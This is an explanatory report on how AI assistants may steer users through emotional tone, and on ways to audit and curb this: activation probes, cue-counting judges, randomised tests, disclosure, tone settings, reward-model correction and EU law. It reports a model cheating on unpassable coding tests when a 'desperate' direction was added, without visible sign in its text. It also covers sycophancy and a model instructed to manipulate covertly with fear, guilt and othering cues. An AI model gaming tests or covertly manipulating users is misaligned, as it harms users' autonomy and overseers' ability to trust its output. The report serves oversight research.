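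Estimating how common steering is across all chats is harder. The provider can correct the flagged share for the monitor's errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct share of steered chats. But if the provider wrongly believes that the false-alarm rate is 4%, it would estimate from the same number of flags that 2.2% of chats are steered. If it believes the rate is 6%, the estimate falls below zero.

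The example also optimistically assumes that somebody knows which chats are steered. A provider cannot know what each borrower would have chosen after a less emotional reply, so it can check a monitor only against human judgements of whether the tone was one-sided.

### Looking inside the model

An overseer with access to the model's internals can also measure what happens as it writes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions in these numbers that correspond to emotions. A direction is a list v of the same length as a list of activations h, and a simple probe multiplies the two term by term and adds up the results:

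score = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

If the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would give (2, 1) a score of 2.0 and (2, −1) a score of 0.4.

To find such directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, and the researchers told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

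Other models contain similar structure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, found that emotion features in a Gemma and a Llama model follow valence and arousal in both English and Chinese. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped how easily a classifier could use a model's activations to tell emotions apart. The map significantly matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. But they built the map only from Reddit comments whose emotion the model had labelled correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

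Probes for emotion can be inaccurate even when a model represents emotions in an orderly way. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) used synthetic sentences to find an emotional subspace and tested probes within it on human-written text from eight datasets in five languages. The probes' average accuracy was only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model.

#### Whether probes detect more than vocabulary

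A probe may succeed simply because sad stories contain sad words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by replacing a model's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging these lists over a whole story discards word order and context.

The averages still separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a story about the target emotion scores higher than a story about another one, so chance is 0.5. Anthropic had not released its original stories, so another model wrote new ones following Anthropic's instructions, including the ban on naming the emotion. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a probe on Claude would compare on the same stories. It does show that banning emotion words is a weak control,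 and that an overseer should test a probe against a simple word-based score before relying on it.

Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence that their directions respond to meaning. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling great. The "terrified" direction was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, although the prompts differed by only one digit. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test cases like this.

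However, the Tylenol result also suggests a problem with using probes to detect tone. The probe responded to the dose, which is content rather than tone, before the model had written anything. A probe for fear could likewise respond to any mention of arrears, even when the text is calmly worded.

A direction built from matched replies should suffer less from this problem. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026), models answered each scenario once neutrally and once with emotion, and the researchers derived directions from the differences in activations. Adding these directions at the highest strength tested raised Qwen2.5-7B's average emotion score from 69.5 to 84.2. As described, though, the method subtracts each emotion's average difference, which a tone probe would need. An overseer could skip that step and average the differences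 directly.

#### Whether a probe shows anything the text does not

Changing a model's activations can change its behaviour without leaving any emotion in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly, and added or subtracted the "desperate" direction in its activations. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the direction and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. In one example with a moderate addition, Claude cheated but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation, so an overseer scoring only the tone of that transcript would have missed the influence.

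This matters less for tone itself, because users read the text and not the activations. If the replies about two mortgages have the same tone, their tone can't steer anyone towards either one, even if a probe scores them differently. The different scores might still indicate a difference in content, since adding the "loving" direction made Claude more sycophantic.

An overseer could also use a probe to predict a reply's emotional tone before the model writes it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores taken just before a reply began correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores taken at the end of the user's message. However, they used only eight prompts and the first 20 tokens of each reply, took both sets of scores from the same probes, and did not ask readers what tone they perceived. An overseer who can wait for the first 20 tokens can score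 the text itself instead of using a probe.

The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when it was hidden. It chose among 15 emotions and was right 76% of the time on held-out dialogues with a hidden emotion, compared with the 7% expected by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. So far, a probe can't reliably detect an emotion hidden behind a neutral reply.

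One proposal is to monitor deployed models for strong activation of emotions such as desperation or anger, which could prompt closer scrutiny. That might catch a model about to do something reckless, but a mild preference for fixed rates would probably not reach the threshold. To detect such a preference, an overseer should compare probe scores between matched replies, as in the audit. The comparison is worth making only if, on new conversations, text scores and probe scores together predict readers' judgements or choices better than text scores alone.

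### Counting manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's study

An overseer could also look for specific manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in a March 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. They measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or actions changed after talking to it (its efficacy).

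The study consisted of nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups then talked to a model with a covert goal for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. In the other, it had no such instructions and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

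Everyone gave their view again and then faced two decisions, one of which involved giving up or risking part of a bonus:

- In the policy experiments, people considered proposals such as police use of live facial recognition. They could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could ask to see an adviser and invest a bonus in their chosen plan.
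- In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up bonus money for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

#### How often the model used the cues

A judge model checked every reply from the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an out-group ("othering and maligning"), casting doubt on people's sources of information, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies written under instructions to use them and in 8.8% of replies written without such instructions. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and othering were the most common.

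The judge did well on clear examples that experts had labelled. Its accuracy was 0.948, its precision (the share of flagged replies that contained the cue) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of cues it caught) was 0.938. It did much worse on harder cases, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each of these replies, and measured against their labels, the judge's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision was 0.699.

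Experts also labelled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge grasps the cues more stably than laypeople do. But 0.15 is very weak agreement, so the result is better evidence that the borderline cases are poorly defined.

False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8%, because the judge found cues in only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone decide. But the judge may well raise more false alarms when a model is arguing for one side.

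Cue rates with simulated users were 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without, roughly twice the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how simulated and real users talk. They also mention that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the replies. Outside auditors who rely on simulated users shouldn't assume that the rates they find apply to customers.

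#### What changed in beliefs and actions

The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the AI did no better than the cards. The first figure in each cell is for the model with instructions to use the cues, and the second is for the model without those instructions. Bold figures have 95% intervals that exclude 1.

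| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

A view counted as "strengthened" if it moved at least halfway from where it started to the end of the scale. Some of these effects are modest in percentage terms. In the petition row, about 40% signed after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 34% after reading the cards.

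Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but they acknowledge that this depends heavily on the cards. The cards strengthened the views of 17% of eligible people in finance and 58% in health. The model instructed to manipulate did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health. The model therefore strengthened the views of a larger share of people in health than in finance, but in health the cards were almost as effective.

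In the finance experiments, people invested in whatever plan they had settled on, so the amount they invested may show their confidence in the plan more than their agreement with the AI.

Results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pool people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show that countries differ in how readily people change their views or act, but not that AI manipulation works better in one country than in another.

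#### Why counting cues does not measure influence

In the policy experiments, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the cue rate but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. For petitions, the gap between the two models was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2.4 to 5.5, so the extra cues could have had a small effect, but not one proportional to their number. Across all three domains, the two models differed significantly on three of the twelve outcomes, all of which concerned beliefs. The model instructed to manipulate was more persuasive on each of these.

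Individual cues were no more reliable. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while othering and casting doubt on people's sources were correlated with more belief change. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple tests, so some may be due to chance. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a model might appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments.

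Counting cues can also miss steering by tone. The anxious mortgage reply at the start of this report makes no false promise and disparages nobody, and a judge might find none of the eight cues in it. Cue counts can still help find attempts at manipulation, but an overseer has to measure what users do to know whether they are being influenced.

Users' own ratings are unlikely to show whether a model's tone favours one choice. In the policy experiments, people rated the model instructed to manipulate 3.50 out of 5 for balance and 4.24 for helpfulness, compared with 3.70 and 4.25 for the other model. These differences are small, so a provider that waited for complaints would have noticed very little.

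### Confirming influence with a randomised test

If an audit finds a tone gap, the provider can test whether it affects users' choices by randomly assigning consenting users to three versions of the assistant. One keeps the gap, one removes it, and one reverses it, so that the variable rate is described more warmly. The content stays the same in all three, and the rewritten versions need the content checks described earlier. The provider then compares which options users choose in each version.

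The reversed version makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the gap moves 2.5% of borrowers towards fixed rates and the reversed gap moves the same share towards variable rates. By the earlier sample-size formula, comparing the original version with the neutral one requires about 6,270 people per group. Comparing the original with the reversed version doubles the difference, so it requires only about 1,570 per group.

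Participants should agree beforehand that the assistant's style may vary and that researchers will record their choices. The researchers can wait until afterwards to explain which feature varied, since explaining it earlier could weaken the effect. They should also protect participants from bad decisions. After recording each choice, they can show everyone the same neutral comparison and let them change their minds before anything becomes binding. Researchers can also use the revised choices to check whether the effect persists after people see the comparison.

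To learn whether the influence is covert, the researchers should ask all participants, after the first choice, whether the assistant seemed to favour an option. If the difference in tone shifts choices, but people who saw it are no more likely to say yes than people who saw the neutral version, the tone has influenced them without their noticing.

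## What can be done when tone is found to steer users

If an audit traces a tone gap to the operator's system prompt, the operator can delete the instruction and repeat the audit. In other cases, operators can disclose the influence to users without changing the text, let users pick a different voice, or change the text by rewriting it or retraining the model. The law can give operators a reason to do any of these. The best experimental evidence is for disclosure, but it comes from testing a chatbot instructed to avoid emotional appeals.

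### Telling users

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a notice telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the preregistered experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because AI had changed people's minds about them in an earlier study. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.6-terra, presented itself as outreach from a campaign. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal.

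The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group saw no notice. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's aim, method and instructions added, including the instruction to hide its aim. This group's banner said the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot received no information about the groups, so it could not adapt to them.

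People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw only the AI label moved 13.1 points, and those who also learned the chatbot's intent moved 6.3. The table gives the differences adjusted for initial attitudes, with 90% intervals in the first results column and 95% in the second.

| | AI label compared with no notice | Label and intent compared with label alone |
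|---|---|---|
| **Support for the policy (0–100)** | +0.06 (−1.97 to 2.08) | −6.83 (−9.26 to −4.40) |
| **Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100)** | +1.35 (−0.96 to 3.65) | −5.02 (−7.78 to −2.26) |
| **Perceived manipulation (1–7)** | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) | +0.62 (0.41 to 0.83) |

The label's null result is more informative than most because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided beforehand what would count as a negligible effect on support. The whole 90% interval had to fall within 3.7 points of zero, and it did. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those not shown the label, 98% knew this, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

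Disclosing intent roughly halved the persuasion, but people still moved by 6.3 points. On average, they rated manipulation at only about 3.2 out of 7, although the card had told them the chatbot would hide its aim. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has little reason to disclose its intent voluntarily.

Some of the reduction may not be real, because the experiment measured only what people said, and people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it did. The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked, or whether the effect would last once people had seen the banner many times.

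Applying the result to tone is an extrapolation, since this chatbot built a logical case. Schwarz and Clore's work on mood gives some reason for optimism. A notice such as "This assistant sounds more worried about variable rates than the figures justify" would give borrowers another explanation for their unease. But in those experiments an explanation weakened only the effect of bad moods, so a notice might protect people from an anxious tone but do little about a cheerful one.

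Disclosure also requires that somebody know about the tone. An operator who asked for an anxious voice can say so, but nobody intended a tone that arose from preference training, so the notice would have to report the result of an audit. Disclosure can also make people too skeptical. The chatbot in the experiment relied on evidence, so people who discounted its arguments because of the warning may have discounted some good ones.

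### Letting users choose the tone

OpenAI announced settings for ChatGPT's tone on 19 December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can choose "More", "Default" or "Less" for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth makes the tone more emotionally neutral but keeps responses as long and complete.

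The page's examples suggest that this is hard to do. The warm and cool replies to a request for job interview tips are both 26 words long, but only the cool one recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. The warm one opens with "You've got this." These are illustrations, not a sample of real replies, but a user who changes the tone may well get different advice too.

Tone settings make some influence less covert, because people who ask for a warm assistant know why it sounds warm. They also mean the company doesn't have to find one voice that suits everyone. Storyboard18's *OpenAI lets users control ChatGPT's enthusiasm and emoji use* (2025) recounts that users first complained about a flattering model and later about a cold one, and that OpenAI then made the cold one warmer.

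The settings have weaknesses as protection against steering, though. Users who haven't noticed an influence have no reason to change them. If 10% of users chose less warmth, and this completely removed the effect of tone on them, the average shift in choices across all users would fall only from one point to 0.9 points. Changing the default would reach far more people.

A setting for overall warmth may also leave the tone gap unchanged. If choosing "Less" lowers the valence scores of an assistant's descriptions of fixed and variable rates by half a point each, the gap between the scores stays the same. None of the settings covers anxiety, and a lender that builds its own assistant would have to offer its own controls.

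### Rewriting replies in a neutral voice

An operator can also put a second model between the assistant and the user. This model lists the facts in the assistant's draft and restates them in a flat tone, and a checker compares the restatement with the list. If the restatement omits or adds a fact, the system tries again or sends the original draft. This works even if nobody knows where the tone came from, and it protects users who never open a settings menu.

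The extra steps take time and money, but errors are a more serious problem. Suppose an assistant's tone changes 10,000 decisions in a million, and a rewriter removes this effect but introduces a factual error in 4% of replies, or 40,000. If a quarter of those errors led to a different decision, rewriting would change as many decisions as it restored, and the users affected by the errors would also have been misinformed. Rewriting therefore makes sense only if the checker is very good or the effect of tone is large.

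Making an assistant's tone neutral also may not make it less persuasive. In the flood experiment, the neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts more than the warm one did, at least when it didn't tailor its answers. An operator who rewrote the warm assistant's replies in a neutral tone could have made a misleading argument more effective.

Flattening the tone can take away comfort. The evidence that supportive chatbots cheer people up can't isolate the effect of tone, but it would be reckless to assume that tone contributes nothing. Somebody who has just lost their job may need more than a list of benefits offices. Flattening can also remove a warning that fits the facts, such as alarm about a household that is close to arrears.

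The operator can neutralise only the passage that compares the options and leave the greeting and the sympathy alone. This avoids many of the drawbacks of neutralising the whole reply. For a mortgage, ordinary software could put the figures in a table instead of a model. Alternatively, the operator can have both options rewritten with the same warmth, which removes the difference in tone between them without making the assistant cold.

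### Correcting the reward model

Developers can try to remove the tone at its source if it comes from preference training. One way is to add pairs of replies that differ only in tone to the reward model's training data and mark them as ties. The reward model then learns that warmth alone earns nothing. Another is to estimate how much reward comes from tone and subtract it:

corrected reward = reward − w × tone score

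where w is the extra reward for each point of tone. The estimate has to be good. Take the earlier example of a model that answers warmly 20% of the time, with raters who prefer the warm version in 64% of comparisons, a reward difference of 0.575. If tone accounts for all of that difference and the developer subtracts all of it, training leaves the share of warm replies at 20%. If the developer subtracts only 0.5, strong training (β = 0.1) still raises the share to about 35%. If the developer subtracts 0.65, the share falls to about 11%. Training amplifies errors in the correction just as it amplifies the original preference.

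Correcting for warmth in general has the same weakness as the warmth setting, because a cooler model can still favour one option. To target the gap, a developer could have the model answer both of two matched prompts and subtract a penalty from the reward for each reply:

corrected reward = reward − λ × |tone gap|

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, a tone gap of 0.8 between the two descriptions lowers each reply's score by 0.4 points. The model can avoid the penalty by making the cooler description warmer or the warmer one cooler, so it can stay friendly. The prompts should describe cases where the two options are about equally suitable. Otherwise, the training will teach the model to describe a worse option, such as a payday loan, as warmly as a better one.

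Both corrections depend on the tool that scores tone. Training a model to score well may remove the emojis that a judge model detects but leave the reassuring phrases that it doesn't. The model's preference may also shift into the content, for instance as a longer list of drawbacks for one option. So after training, the developer needs to check the facts again and have people, not the same judge model, score the tone.

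Correcting for warmth in general also takes more comfort away from users than rewriting does, because it affects conversations about grief as well as those about mortgages. Accuracy is less of a concern, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies mostly stayed as accurate as before or became more accurate.

### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban applies only if four conditions are all met, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves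 authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Suppose a lender in an EU country uses an assistant that gives only accurate figures but describes the lender's own mortgage more warmly than a rival's.

The first condition is that someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This is easy to prove, and it covers both the lender and the company that supplied the assistant.

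The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Warm wording is probably not subliminal, since most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly. It isn't deceptive if everything the assistant says is true and nothing misleads. That leaves purposeful manipulation, which the Commission understands as a technique designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Its examples include background sounds or images that make users anxious enough to act in seriously harmful ways, and an anxious voice is close to that.

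No human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission mentions that a system may learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, which would include preference training. But it excludes incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. It also accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions, and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. A lender therefore has a good defence if its assistant openly sells the lender's own mortgages, but a much weaker one if the assistant claims to compare the whole market impartially. The best evidence would be the system prompt and any records of the lender testing different voices, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

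The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. An authority can act before this happens if it is likely. Suppose a randomised test finds that 55% of borrowers choose the lender's mortgage with the tone gap and 50% without it. If the gap put nobody off, it changed the decision of about one in eleven of those who chose the mortgage with it, but nobody can tell which ones. The lender could argue that every borrower was informed because they all saw the correct figures. Quizzing both groups on the costs and risks would help to settle that.

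The last condition is significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely, and the case would probably fail here. If the lender's mortgage costs €50 a month more than the rival's, a borrower loses €3,000 over five years. That might be significant for a family in debt but only annoying for a rich one. The guidelines take the number of people affected into account, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. The ban is therefore poorly suited to small losses spread over a million customers. Experiments can't easily provide the missing evidence of harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. An authority would have to look at what happened to actual customers.

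One of two other rules that may suit such cases better is Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission says that over-indebtedness can count as such a situation but loneliness does not. The provision could apply to an assistant that used its most soothing tone only with people already struggling to repay debt.

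Unlike the AI Act, EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and according to the guidelines, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. The lender's tone still has to count as misleading or aggressive, but an experiment with ordinary borrowers would be much more useful evidence under the directive than under the AI Act.

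An operator can improve its position under the AI Act by taking precautions. The guidelines recommend clear disclosures, user controls and measures to reduce harm, so a record of tone audits and the operator's response to them should help. The Commission also says that telling users they are talking to an AI can reduce deception, but given the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, no one should rely on that label to reduce persuasion.

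### The code of practice and companies' own rules

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Those that sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if necessary and report to the AI Office before release. They must also monitor the model after release and report serious incidents, within 15 days if they learn that it was involved in serious harm to someone's health.

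The code covers systemic risks, which must arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, so one lender's biased assistant is unlikely to qualify. A slight tone gap in a model that hundreds of millions of people use is a stronger candidate because, under the code, wide reach can add to a systemic risk. The code also calls for evaluations with large enough samples and adequate statistical power, so testing for a one-point shift in choices would take tens of thousands of people per group. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or access to a model.

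Companies also publish their own rules. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues also cite public documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas. DeepMind's level concerns a model's capabilities and the severity of the possible harm, so a model that described one kind of mortgage slightly too warmly to every user who asked could still fall well below it.

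A rule on tone would need a numerical limit. A company could promise, for example, that its model's descriptions of equally suitable options will differ in tone by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. An auditor could test this the way Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the AI label, by checking whether the whole 90% interval falls inside the limit. With the 400 independent pairs and standard error of 0.04 from the earlier audit, the model would pass only if the measured gap was below about 0.03. With 1,600 pairs, it could pass with a gap of up to about 0.07. The company would have a reason to pay for a larger audit, because a small one would be harder to pass.
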